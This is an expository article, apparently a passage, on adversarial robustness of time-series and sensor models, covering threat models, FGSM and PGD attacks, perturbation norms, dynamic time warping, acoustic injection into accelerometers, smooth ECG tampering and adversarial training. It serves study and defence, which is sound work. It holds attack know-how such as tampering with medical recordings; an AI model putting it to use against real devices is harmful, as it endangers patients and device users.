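# Adversarial Training and Randomized Smoothing for Time-Series Models under Sensor Perturbation

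## Sensor windows, model errors and the three defences

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine-learning model keeps giving correct outputs when an attacker or a fault slightly alters its input. Researchers found that spam filters lacked it, then image classifiers, and later models that take readings from sensors in activity trackers, engines, electricity meters and satellites. Three defences from image classification are now also used for these sensor models. Adversarial training adds deliberately altered examples to the training data, noise-tolerant losses reduce the influence of corrupted data on training, and randomized smoothing replaces a single prediction with a vote among predictions on many noisy copies of the input.

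### A sensor on the wrist

An accelerometer measures acceleration along three axes. *CAPTURE-24* (2024) describes a large public dataset of recordings from accelerometers that 151 adults wore on the wrist for about 24 hours. The sensor takes 100 readings a second on each axis. Participants also wore a chest camera that took a picture every 30 seconds, and trained researchers used the pictures to label each wearer's activity (*Classification of 24-hour movement behaviors from wrist-worn accelerometer data*, 2025). A model trained on these data has to infer the activity from the wrist readings alone.

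The model takes one window at a time as input. A *window* is a stretch of T consecutive readings on one or more channels, and a *channel* is one measured quantity, here one axis. The CAPTURE-24 researchers cut the recordings into 922,199 non-overlapping ten-second windows. Each window has 1,000 readings on each of three channels, so the model receives 3,000 numbers.

A *classifier* maps a window to one label from a fixed list. CAPTURE-24 has ten labels, including sleep, sitting, walking and bicycling. A *forecaster* maps a window to the readings that come next, such as the acceleration over the following second or a household's electricity use over the following day. An *anomaly detector* maps a window to a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Many detectors contain a forecaster. They compare its predictions with the sensor's next readings and treat a large difference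 as a sign of an anomaly.

A *perturbation* is the difference between the readings the model receives and the readings it should have received. Some perturbations are *sensor faults*, which have a technical cause. The workshop slides *Security and Robustness of Time-Series Machine Learning* list miscalibration, timing delays and changes in sensor orientation among the natural disturbances of wearables. If the strap slips and the sensor turns on the wrist, acceleration from one axis appears on another. An *adversarial perturbation* is one that somebody chooses, within stated limits, to make the model err.

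Those limits belong to the *threat model*, which is the set of perturbations a defence is meant to withstand and what the attacker knows. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise defenders to assume an attacker who knows everything about the model and the defence (the "white-box" case), since a defence that withstands this attacker also withstands one who knows less. The attacker's aim also matters. Against a classifier, the aim is usually to cause a wrong label. Against a forecaster, the attacker may want larger errors in general or a steady bias upward or downward, as *INTARG* (2026) notes. Against an anomaly detector, the attacker can hide a real anomaly or set off false alarms.

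Both training and attacks rely on the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong an output is. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If the wearer is walking and the model gives "walking" a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11; at a probability of 0.1, it is 2.30. Forecasters usually use the squared difference between predicted and actual readings. The *gradient* of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each quantity that can vary. Training computes the gradient with respect to the model's weights and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker computes it with respect to the 3,000 readings to find whether raising or lowering each one makes the output worse.

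The size of a perturbation can be measured with either of two norms. The *L2 norm* is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in a window, and the *L-infinity norm* is the largest single change. A spike of 1 g (one unit of gravitational acceleration) in a single reading has a value of 1 in both norms. A shift of 0.1 g in each of 100 readings also has an L2 norm of 1, but its L-infinity norm is only 0.1. This difference doesn't establish which norm better describes a small change to a sensor signal, and neither may be right.

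### Chosen changes and random noise

A model that works on real data copes with some sensor noise, but it may still fail under a deliberately chosen change of the same size. A toy classifier shows why. It takes the 100 readings in one second of one channel, multiplies each by a weight of 0.05, adds the results, and predicts "walking" if the sum is above zero.

Suppose first that independent random noise with standard deviation 0.1 hits every reading. Some errors push the score up and others push it down, and most of the effect cancels. The standard deviation of the change in the score is

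0.1 × √(100 × 0.05²) = 0.05.

Now let an attacker move every reading by exactly 0.1, each in the direction that lowers the score. Nothing cancels, and the score falls by

100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5,

which is ten times the standard deviation under noise. The attacker has not used a bigger perturbation in the L2 sense: the noise has an L2 norm of about 1, and the chosen change has an L2 norm of exactly 1. Only the direction differs.

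For a window with a score of 0.3, Gaussian noise would have to deviate by six standard deviations to turn "walking" into something else, which happens about once in a billion draws. An attacker can cause the same error by lowering each reading by just over 0.06, a weakness that testing with random noise would almost certainly miss. Carlini and colleagues note more generally that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure in a system that fails once in a billion trials.

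The gap between the effects of chosen changes and random noise widens with the length of the window. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, observed that a chosen change of fixed size per input shifts a linear score in proportion to the number of inputs. The effect of random noise grows only with the square root of that number, so for weights of equal size the ratio between the two effects is also the square root. That ratio is 10 for 100 readings and about 55 for the 3,000 numbers in a CAPTURE-24 window. A lower sampling rate reduces the ratio for a window of the same duration. *Learning Human Health and Diseases from 24-hour Wrist Movement* (2026) lists another activity dataset, WISDM, recorded at 20 readings a second. Ten seconds on three axes at that rate produce 600 numbers and a ratio of about 24.

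*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves that, for linear classifiers, a perturbation in a random direction must be √d times as large as the smallest adversarial one to change the label, where d is the number of inputs. This holds with high probability and up to constant factors. If an attacker can use only a random subspace of m dimensions, the factor drops to √(d/m). An attacker limited to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only about ten times as large as the smallest adversarial one, which may still be small in absolute terms.

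Because every weight in the example is positive, the attacker's best choice is to shift all readings by the same amount, which a badly calibrated sensor can also do without an attacker. If half the weights were negative, a constant shift would mostly cancel out, but an attacker would raise some readings and lower others. Whether an ordinary fault comes close to the worst case therefore depends on the model's weights as well as the fault.

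It is less certain how well the toy case explains deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption of linearity and found it false for the networks studied, which were markedly less linear along the attack direction than along random ones. Fawzi and colleagues extended their result to nonlinear classifiers, but only where the boundary between classes curves little. The arithmetic explains how small changes can add up, but it does not fully explain why a trained network fails.

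### From images to sensor data

Adversarial examples are older than deep learning. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces early cases to 1988 and to work on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently showed how to find them by following gradients, and one group did so on deep networks for images. Goodfellow and colleagues then introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes each input value by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. When they changed each pixel in images of handwritten digits by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the images.

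Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) ran the first broad test on time series in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*. They trained a residual network, then among the best classifiers for such data, on each of the 85 datasets in the UCR archive, the field's standard collection of single-channel series. They then attacked it with FGSM and the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes several small steps instead of FGSM's single large one. With an L-infinity limit of 0.1, FGSM cut accuracy by 43.2% on average and BIM by 56.89%. The altered series also fooled a second network with a different architecture, cutting its accuracy by 38.2% and 42.8% respectively, so an attacker does not need the exact model.

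Short series were harder to attack. The archive's shortest, Italian electricity demand with 24 readings per series, was the second most resistant dataset, and both attacks needed a limit of at least 0.3 to have an effect. This is consistent with the linear score, since fewer readings mean fewer small changes to add up. Other factors mattered too, since three simulated datasets were also among the six hardest to attack.

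Tariq, Le and Woo (2022), in *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability*, attacked anomaly detectors with FGSM and projected gradient descent (PGD), a close relative of BIM that starts from a random point within the limit. The limit was again 0.1, on data standardized to mean zero and standard deviation one. They scored detectors by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies found and reaches 1 for a perfect detector. Under PGD, MTAD-GAT's F1 fell from 0.950 to 0.687 on data from a Mars rover, and MSCRED's fell from 0.890 to 0.492 on synthetic data.

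Tariq and colleagues write that the attacked MSCRED detector flagged everything as anomalous, but such a detector would catch every anomaly, so its recall should be 1, not the 0.500 they report. Their abstract also says that performance fell to 0%, but none of the F1 scores in the main results supports this.

Tariq and colleagues' most practical case, which does not depend on F1, is a third detector that the Korean Aerospace Research Institute was using to monitor a satellite. PGD raised the detector's prediction error on one subsystem from 0.081 to 3.391, far above the alarm threshold, so an attacker could produce false alarms at will. The detector's developers reproduced the attack on the deployed system, which was offline when the paper was written.

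Researchers also adapted image attacks to forecasting models by replacing the classification loss with squared error, as *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) recounts. Large pretrained forecasters are also vulnerable. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) cites an attack that needs only queries, not gradients, to mislead forecasters built on language models. *GENADA* (2026) describes two of the early attacks, FGSM and PGD, as standard baselines.

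### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

*Clean accuracy* is accuracy on unaltered data. *Robust accuracy* is accuracy under a particular attack with a particular limit. *Certified accuracy* at a given radius is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose predicted label provably stays the same under any perturbation up to that radius.

Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 windows of wrist-sensor data, with perturbations limited to 0.5 in the L2 norm. It labels 900 windows correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90%. Under an attack, 620 of those are still labelled correctly, so its robust accuracy against that attack is 62%. A proof shows that no perturbation within the limit can change the label of 480 correctly labelled windows, so its certified accuracy is 48%. Users care about accuracy under the worst perturbation within the limit, which lies between 48% and 62%. The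 remaining uncertainty comes from 140 windows that withstood the attack but aren't covered by the proof. A better attack can lower the upper bound, and a better proof can raise the lower one.

The 62% applies only to the attack that was tried, because a window that withstands one attack may still be vulnerable to another. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found a clear example in FordA, a dataset of engine-noise recordings with 500 readings each. When they raised the limit, FGSM stopped fooling the network, and anyone who had tried only FGSM might have called the model robust. At the same limits, BIM brought accuracy down to almost 0%. They attribute this to FGSM moving every reading by the full amount, whether or not that helps, while BIM can adjust its changes at each step.

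Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, and no number of failed attacks can show that. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes one useful check, which is to run the same attack on a version of the defence altered to be certainly vulnerable. If the attack still fails, it was too weak to support any claim about the original defence.

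The record suggests that such checks are needed. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) reports that 13 defences published after guidelines for proper testing had appeared were less robust than claimed. In *Position* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues judge that even robustness to norm-limited perturbations remains "largely unsolved" and that many evaluations still lack rigour.

### What each defence changes

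Adversarial training changes the training data. At each stage the developer computes perturbations against the current model, usually with FGSM or PGD, and trains on the altered windows with their correct labels. The model should then resist attacks like those it was trained on, but this expectation is empirical. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) stresses that there is no theoretical guarantee.

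A noise-tolerant loss changes the training objective to limit how much a few corrupted readings or wrong labels can affect the model's weights. This is useful when the sensor that supplied the training data was faulty. By itself, the loss does not bound how much an attacker can change the model's output by perturbing a new window.

Randomized smoothing changes how predictions are made. The base model labels many copies of the window, each with fresh Gaussian noise, and the smoothed model returns the label with the most votes. If that label wins by a large enough margin, a theorem gives a certified radius within which no perturbation, from an attacker or a fault, can change the smoothed model's label.

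## What counts as a small change to a sensor signal

A robust accuracy or a certified radius holds only for perturbations within a stated limit, which most researchers express as a norm. They took this practice from image classification, where the argument for it assumes that a new label is a failure only if the altered picture still shows the same thing, that a picture people can't tell from the original still shows the same thing, and that people don't notice a change with a small norm. If all three assumptions hold, every picture close to a correctly labelled one should get the same label.

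The third premise is weak even for pictures. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that norms are only a stand-in for human perception, and that a small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives examples of both failures. A slight rotation is almost invisible but can have a large norm, while removing a few important edges can have a small norm and still change what people see. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) offers one alternative, which compares the activations that two images produce inside a neural network, using a distance fitted to people's judgements of similarity.

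The second premise is also a problem for sensor signals. Cardiologists read electrocardiograms (ECGs), but hardly anyone reads acceleration traces, and the labels in CAPTURE-24 come from camera pictures instead. When no one is practised at reading a signal, "looks the same" gives little guidance on how large a change to allow.

### A delay and a spike at the same distance

Take a sine wave of amplitude 1 that repeats every 50 readings, in a window of 100 readings. At the 100 readings a second of the CAPTURE-24 sensor, this is one second of a regular movement. Now delay the signal by two readings, or 20 milliseconds. The change at reading t is

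sin(2πt/50) − sin(2π(t − 2)/50) = 0.251 × cos(2π(t − 1)/50),

so no reading changes by more than about 0.25. The squared cosines add up to 50 over the two cycles, and the L2 distance is 0.251 × √50 = 1.77. A single spike of 1.77 in an otherwise perfect signal has exactly the same L2 distance. The delay leaves the shape of the movement intact, whereas the spike is nearly twice as high as the wave itself.

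The same sine wave gives these values for other common changes:

| Change to the sine wave | Largest change (L-infinity) | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Gain error: every reading 10% too large | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Independent noise, standard deviation 0.1 | about 0.27 | about 1.0 |
| Delay of two readings | 0.25 | 1.77 |
| One spike | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Drift rising steadily from 0 to 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.89 |
| Readings stuck at zero for the whole second cycle | 1.00 | 5.00 |

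An L2 limit of 1.5 allows the noise but excludes the 20-millisecond delay, even though the delay leaves a cleaner signal. The limit also becomes stricter for delays as the window grows. Over 1,000 readings, the same delay has an L2 norm of 5.6, which is larger than the stuck sensor's norm in the table.

Norms can also be too lenient. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (Wang, Xiong and Lou, 2023) shows two ECG curves at the same L-infinity distance (2.88) from a third, although one looks much further away. A norm limit can also allow an attacker to remove a small detail that decides the label. Each normal heartbeat begins with a low bump, the P wave, and its absence is one sign of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. An L-infinity limit as large as the height of that bump would let an attacker erase it from every beat.

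### Four causes and their limits

A developer can also base the limit on what causes the perturbation. *Independent measurement noise* arises mainly in the sensor's electronics. Nobody chooses its direction, and the developer can measure its typical size by recording from a sensor at rest. It has no strict maximum, so its natural limit is a standard deviation.

*Structured faults* include drift, gain errors, stuck or missing readings, and timing errors. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) lists several of these as recurring problems in sensor streams. They can be large, as the table shows, but a few numbers describe each one, such as a slope for drift, a factor for a gain error, or a start and duration for a stuck reading. The sensor's measuring range and the time until repair limit these values. Preprocessing can remove some of these faults. Z-normalization subtracts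 each channel's mean over the window and divides by its standard deviation, so it cancels an offset or gain error that stays constant over the window, but not drift within it.

The harm a structured fault does depends on its shape as well as its size. *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise* describes networks that classify ECGs converted to images. Baseline wander, a slow drift of the whole trace, lowered their F1 score by less than 0.04. Electrode movement and motion artefacts lowered it by about 0.1 or 0.2, depending on the conversion method. These results probably understate the harm from baseline wander, because some recordings were too short to contain much of it and one of the conversion methods removes it by design.

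*Digital tampering* changes readings after the sensor has recorded them. An attacker who can edit the file or data stream can set each reading to any value the format allows. FGSM and PGD assume this kind of attacker, who is limited by access to the data and by the risk that a person or an automatic check notices the change.

*Physical interference* acts on the sensor itself and needs no access to the data. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of such attacks, distinguishes two weaknesses. A sensor may respond to the right kind of signal outside its intended range, as when a microphone picks up ultrasound. It may also respond to the wrong kind of signal, as when laser light produces a false recording in a microphone. Most of the reviewed attacks assume that the attacker can't touch the victim's sensor but has studied an identical one. The physics of the sensor then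 determines which false readings are possible.

### Sound waves and accelerometers

The best-known case involves the small accelerometer chips in phones and wristbands, which measure how far a mass on tiny springs moves. Sound also moves the mass, most strongly at its natural frequency. *WALNUT* (Trippel, Weisse and colleagues, 2017) models the result as the true acceleration plus a sine wave. The sine wave is much faster than any body movement, and a well-designed chip filters it out. If the filter is poor, some of the wave gets through and appears as a slower oscillation, because the chip samples too slowly to follow it. A poor amplifier can clip the wave more on one side than the other, which leaves a constant offset in the readings.

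Trippel and colleagues tested 20 accelerometer models from five makers and found that sound could produce false oscillations in 75% of them and false constant readings in 65%. With a cheap speaker, they made a Fitbit activity tracker count 3,000 false steps an hour. CISA's *MEMS Accelerometer Hardware Design Flaws (Update A)* (2017), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, reports that four of the makers confirmed the flaws and that an attacker would probably have to be close to the device.

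These perturbations vary much less than digital tampering. A wave of fixed frequency has only two free dimensions, its strength and its timing. If those were random dimensions among the 3,000 in a CAPTURE-24 window, then by the formula of Fawzi and colleagues, the wave would have to be, up to a constant factor, about √(3,000/2) ≈ 39 times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the model's prediction. But they are not random, and the model can be especially sensitive to them. For instance, a poor amplifier can produce the constant offset that harms the toy walking classifier most.

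More recent work shows that precise control is hard outside the laboratory. In *Siren Song*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) directed sound at virtual- and mixed-reality headsets, which combine motion sensors with cameras to track the wearer's position. They first simulated a constant error in the motion data fed to an open-source tracking program. An error of 2.1 m/s² on one axis, about a fifth of gravity, put the estimated position 1.1 metres off by the end of a ten-second recording. An error above about 6 m/s² on that axis made the program lose track and reset the position to its starting point, because the motion data no longer matched the camera images.

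Huang and colleagues consider it difficult to induce a steady error of the attacker's choosing in a real headset, because the sensor sits inside the casing and the surroundings keep changing. Their attacks on a commercial headset, the HoloLens 2, instead produced resets and small drifts, which were still enough to interfere with a wearer's input.

The cameras therefore made some attacks easy to notice but did not make them harmless. Xiao and colleagues similarly conclude that, in general, combining several sensors helps but cannot completely prevent attacks of this kind. *SenTrojan* (2026) adds that the attacker needs an existing hardware flaw and must keep emitting the signal for the effect to last. It then examines an attacker who, rather than relying on an existing flaw, builds one into the sensor's circuits in advance.

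### Smoothness as a test of plausibility

Where experts read the signal, a tampered recording has to look real to them. Han, Hu and colleagues (2020) studied this case in *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*. They trained a network on single-lead ECGs, the kind a smartwatch records, to distinguish normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythms and noise. The network classified 88% of the test recordings correctly. Their preprint, *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019), describes the method in full.

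Ordinary PGD fooled the network but left square waves in the trace, with sharp edges that no heart produces. Each PGD step uses only the sign of the gradient, so it moves every reading up or down by the same amount. Where the sign changes between neighbouring readings, the perturbation can jump by up to twice its size limit.

Han and colleagues therefore replaced each value of the perturbation with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. With weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, for example, a perturbation of

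0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1

becomes, away from the ends,

0.1, 0.05, −0.05, −0.1,

and the single jump of 0.2 turns into steps of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.05. The study averaged the results of five bell-shaped sets of weights, which spanned between 5 and 19 readings.

Smoothing a finished attack would weaken it, since it averages away changes that the attack relies on. Han and colleagues instead ran PGD on the unsmoothed perturbation while computing the loss on the smoothed one:

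altered signal = original + smooth(θ), with every value of θ between −ε and ε.

PGD adjusts θ to raise the model's loss on the altered signal. The smoothing weights are positive and add up to one, so the smoothed perturbation also stays within ε. The smooth perturbations are therefore a subset of those that the L-infinity limit allows.

The attack changed the diagnosis for 74% of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly. For 87.6% of the recordings with a successful attack, adding noise to the altered signal and smoothing it again could still produce adversarial examples, so the attack did not depend on exact signal values.

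Two clinicians then checked whether the altered recordings still showed the same rhythm. On average, they put the original and altered recordings in the same class for 246.5 of 250 pairs. This is direct evidence that the true label stays the same, which using a norm limit usually means assuming. In a separate test, the clinicians tried to tell original recordings from altered ones and succeeded for 95% of the pairs with ordinary PGD and 62% with the smooth attack. Guessing would give 50%, and the better clinician reached 65% on 100 pairs, so the preprint's description of the altered signals as "indistinguishable" is slightly too strong.

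The attack requires the ability to edit the recording, and Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020) reports that the researchers thought a hacker would struggle to repeat it on data from a real device. But Han and colleagues also mention biased clinical trials and false insurance claims, where the person with a motive may already have the data.

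A smoothness constraint suits ECG tampering but not every perturbation. Real sensors also produce abrupt changes, such as spikes, dropouts and stuck readings, which a defence designed only for smooth changes does not cover.

### Dynamic time warping

Smoothness narrows the set of allowed changes. Dynamic time warping (DTW) widens it to include small delays, which the L2 norm treats as large changes. It pairs the readings of two windows before comparing them, and the pairing follows three rules:

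- The first readings form a pair, and so do the last readings.
- From one pair to the next, the position in each window stays the same or moves forward by one, and at least one of the two positions moves.
- Every reading belongs to at least one pair.

The DTW distance is the square root of the smallest sum of squared differences over all permitted pairings. Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026) give essentially these rules in *Fortifying Time Series*, but write that a pairing of two windows with T readings each contains exactly T pairs. Taken literally, this would allow only readings at equal times to be paired, and DTW would be the same as the L2 distance. In the standard definition, a pairing can contain up to 2T − 1 pairs.

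Consider the series A = (0, 1, 3, 1, 0) and B = (0, 0, 1, 3, 1), which is A delayed by one step. Comparing equal times gives an L2 distance of √(0 + 1 + 4 + 4 + 1) = 3.16. The best DTW pairing is:

| Position in A | Position in B | Readings | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 and 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
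| 5 | 5 | 0 and 1 | 1 |

The DTW distance is √1 = 1. No pairing gives a smaller distance, because the last readings must be paired with each other and they differ by 1.

A computer finds the best pairing by filling in a grid with one cell for each pair of readings. The value in each cell is the squared difference between its two readings plus the smallest value among the three cells that can come just before it in a pairing. The grid for two windows of 1,000 readings each has a million cells.

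DTW distance separates the delay from the spike, although both have an L2 distance of 1.77. The sine wave and its delayed copy have a DTW distance of about 0.39, all of it from the two ends, where the rules force unequal readings to be paired. Over 1,000 readings, the DTW distance stays at 0.39 while the L2 distance rises to 5.6. A spike of 1.77 on a crest of the wave keeps a DTW distance of 1.77 because the original has no higher reading to pair with it.

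DTW distance can also be far too small. Suppose one machine switches on at the second of 100 readings and another at the ninety-ninth, and both signals jump from 0 to 1. Their DTW distance is zero, although they differ at 97 readings. Similarly, atrial fibrillation makes the intervals between heartbeats in an ECG irregular, and warping can even them out while adding little to the distance. The usual remedy is a band, which allows pairs only between readings at most w steps apart. With w = 2, the distance for the delayed sine stays small, but the distance between the two machines' signals is no longer small. The choice of w depends on how much delay is harmless for the task.

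### When the limit is too generous

DTW can always pair equal times, so the DTW distance is never larger than the L2 distance. A DTW limit therefore allows every change that an L2 limit of the same size allows, as well as others. This helps if norm limits are too strict, but Belkhouja and Doppa (2022) argue in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features* that they are often too loose. In their experiments, norm-limited attacks changed signals by more than the distance between signals from different classes. A signal changed that much may belong to another class. The model's new label would then not be an error, and training the model to keep the old label would teach it a mistake.

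If two windows with different labels are a distance d apart in the L2 norm, their midpoint lies d/2 from each. A classifier that is correct and robust for both at a radius of d/2 would have to give the midpoint two labels. For a monitor that must report delays of 20 milliseconds, the sine wave and its delayed copy have different labels, so no model can be correct and robust for both at an L2 radius of 0.89 or more. An attacker with a DTW limit of 0.39 can turn one into the other.

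One could reply that this objection applies to the size of the limit, not to norms in general. A developer can measure the distances between windows with different labels and set the limit below half the smallest distance. But if the classes differ only in a small detail, that limit may be too small to cover even ordinary noise.

The comparison of distances also doesn't show that a perturbation changes the signal's class, because a window of 3,000 numbers can change in a great many directions and few of them lead towards another class. A perturbation can be larger than the gap between two classes and still leave the signal recognisable. Only checking the altered signals can show whether their labels have changed, and the clinicians who did this in the ECG study found that almost none had.

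Another reply is that the true label depends on the process being monitored, not on the readings. Editing a recording does not alter the patient's heart rhythm, and a stuck sensor does not stop the wearer from walking. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* takes this view and judges forecasts against the future state of the monitored process, whatever happened to the input. A perturbation of the readings then never changes the label, but it can destroy the information needed to find it. If altered readings from a walk are identical to those of somebody sitting still, no model that sees only those readings can be right about both. The objection therefore still applies in a different form, because under a limit that allows such changes, no model can be correct on every allowed input.

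Researchers have also added conditions to the norm. Belkhouja and Doppa keep statistics such as the mean and standard deviation close to their original values. Wang and colleagues combine an L-infinity limit with the Wasserstein distance, which treats readings as amounts to be moved along the time axis. Their simple version sums the absolute values of the running total of the changes. If each of 100 readings is offset by 0.1, the running total grows from 0.1 to 10 and the distance is 505. If the changes alternate between +0.1 and −0.1, the running total keeps returning to zero and the distance is 5.

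Both perturbations have an L2 norm of 1 and an L-infinity norm of 0.1. The Wasserstein limit favours the rapid alternation and penalises the constant offset, whereas Han and colleagues' smoothing would remove almost all of the alternation and leave the offset nearly unchanged. These conditions reflect different ideas of what a natural change looks like, and a developer has to choose between them based on what could happen to the sensor. The relevant change is a delay up to some maximum for a clock error, an offset for a chip with a poor amplifier, and whatever a cardiologist would accept for an edited ECG.

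## Adversarial training with FGSM and PGD

Once a developer has set a limit on perturbations, adversarial training tries to make the model correct on every altered window within it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed this aim as a maximum inside a minimum:

minimize over θ the average, over the training windows, of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

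Here θ is the model's weights, x is a window, y is its correct label, L is the loss, and S is the set of perturbations δ that the threat model allows. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the allowed perturbation with the highest loss. The developer solves the outer minimization by finding weights that keep this highest loss low. With cross-entropy, a highest loss below 0.69 is enough to protect a window, because the correct label then has a probability above one half under every allowed perturbation.

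For the toy walking classifier, the inner maximum has an exact solution. Under an L-infinity limit of ε, the attacker can lower the score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose a reading averages +m in walking windows and −m in all others. A positive weight w on this reading moves the average score by w × m in the right direction, but the attacker can move it back by w × ε. If m is smaller than ε, the attacker can more than cancel the benefit, so adversarial training tends to push the weight towards zero.

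Deep networks have no such formula, and their loss can have many separate peaks within the limit. FGSM and PGD are searches that can find a high loss but can't show that no higher one exists.

### One FGSM step on five readings

FGSM treats the loss as a straight line in every reading and takes a single step:

altered window = x + ε × sign(gradient of L with respect to x).

A classifier multiplies five readings by fixed weights, adds the results and subtracts 1. For the window below, the score is 1.3 − 1 = 0.3. The logistic function turns this into a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.3) = 0.57 for "walking", the correct label, so the loss is 0.55. The gradient of the loss with respect to each reading is that reading's weight times −(1 − 0.57). Each reading can change by at most 0.1.

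| | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weight | 0.5 | −1.0 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Gradient of the loss | −0.21 | 0.43 | −0.85 | 0.21 | −0.43 |
| FGSM step | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Altered value | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The altered window has a score of −0.2. The probability of "walking" falls to 0.45, the loss rises to 0.80, and the label changes.

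FGSM moves the first reading as far as the third, although the third has four times the effect on the score. This step is the best choice under an L-infinity limit, but not under an L2 limit. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (2025) argues that a step proportional to the gradient raises the loss more than a sign step of the same L2 norm. Here, the FGSM step has an L2 norm of 0.224 and lowers the score by 0.50. A proportional step of the same norm lowers it by 0.57, but moves the third reading by 0.175, which exceeds the L-infinity limit.

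### Many small steps: PGD

PGD takes smaller steps of size α and brings the perturbation back inside the limit after each one:

new δ = project(δ + α × sign(gradient of L at x + δ)).

For an L-infinity limit, the projection clips each change separately. If the limit is 0.1 and a step takes one reading's change from 0.08 to 0.13, the projection sets it to 0.1. For an L2 limit, the projection shrinks the whole perturbation. Changes of 0.3 and 0.4 have a norm of 0.5, so with a limit of 0.4 the projection multiplies both by 0.8, which gives 0.24 and 0.32.

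Recomputing the gradient at each step helps when the loss is curved. Suppose the score for "walking" is 100 × (δ − 0.05)² − 0.1, where δ is the change in one reading. With no change, the score is 0.15 and the label is correct. The score falls at first as δ grows, so FGSM raises the reading by the full limit of 0.1, where the score is 0.15 again and the label is still correct. PGD with steps of 0.025 reaches δ = 0.05 after two steps, where the score is −0.1 and the label is wrong.

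PGD starts from a random point because different starts can lead to different peaks in the loss. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts around individual images and found that the final losses were close together, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They didn't rule out isolated higher peaks, and their evidence comes from images of digits and objects, not sensor data.

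Later variants mostly change how the attack takes each step. *ReLATE+* (2025) describes one that carries over momentum from earlier steps to avoid poor local maxima, and another, AutoPGD, that adjusts the step size during the attack.

### The training loop

The complete procedure is:

1. Draw a batch of training windows with their correct labels or, for a forecaster, the readings that followed.
2. Give each window a random starting perturbation within the limit.
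3. Run K steps of PGD against the current model, with the weights held fixed.
4. Add the resulting perturbations to the windows and compute the loss against the original labels.
5. Adjust the weights to lower this loss, with the perturbations held fixed.
6. Discard the perturbations and go on to the next batch.

PGD training becomes FGSM training when the attack starts from the unaltered window and takes one step the size of the full perturbation limit. The developer discards the perturbations after each weight update because they were computed for the old weights.

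Step 5 doesn't account for how the worst perturbation changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient of the maximum equals the gradient at the point where the maximum occurs. Most networks don't meet the theorem's conditions exactly, and PGD only approximates the maximum, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

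Each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass, so training with K steps takes up to about K + 1 times as long as usual. In *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification*, Yi Han (2025; not the lead author of the ECG study) found that training with 40 steps on the UCR archive took 22 times as long as usual for one network and 38 times as long for another.

The network must also be large enough to learn from adversarial examples. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, some learned to give every image the same label, although the same networks could learn the task from unaltered images. This could be a problem for wearables, where limited processing power and battery life make small models preferable.

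### Choices that sensor data force

A single L-infinity limit makes little sense when channels have different units. A wristband might record acceleration with a standard deviation of 0.02 g and heart rate with a standard deviation of 15 beats a minute. A limit of 0.1 in raw units would be five standard deviations for acceleration but less than a hundredth of a standard deviation for heart rate. Setting the limit to a tenth of each channel's standard deviation gives 0.002 g and 1.5 beats a minute. The fraction can also vary by channel if one sensor is noisier or easier to tamper with than another.

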